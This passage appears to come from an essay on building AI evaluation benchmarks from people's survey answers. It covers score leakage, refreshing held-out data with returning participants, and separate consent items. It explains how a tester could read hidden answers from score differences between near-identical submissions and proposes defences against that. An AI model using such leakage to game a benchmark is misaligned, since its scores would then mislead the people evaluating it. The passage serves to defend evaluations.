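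A badly designed server would still leak answers. If it reported the exact number of correct predictions, a tester could submit two sets of predictions that differed only in Tom's answer to one yes-or-no question, and the difference in score would reveal what Tom had said. The organisation should limit the number of submissions and report rounded scores for large groups of questions. It could still publish baselines, such as the score from predicting the mean answer to each question, so that readers could judge the results.

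Another safeguard is to collect new answers. Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for new studies, so their answers could not have been in the training data of the models tested. If enough participants were willing to return, a tester could do the same every year and publish the old answers once new ones replaced them. Other researchers could then check the old data without exposing the current test.

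New projects could also ask for separate permissions. Rothschild and colleagues recommend a distinct section or consent item for riskier uses of AI, with a chance to opt out where possible. Daniel could then let companies test assistants on his survey answers but keep his interview for academics. Tom might not let companies or academics build a twin that answers questions he has skipped. Some people would refuse the wider uses, so the sample for those uses would be smaller and perhaps less representative.
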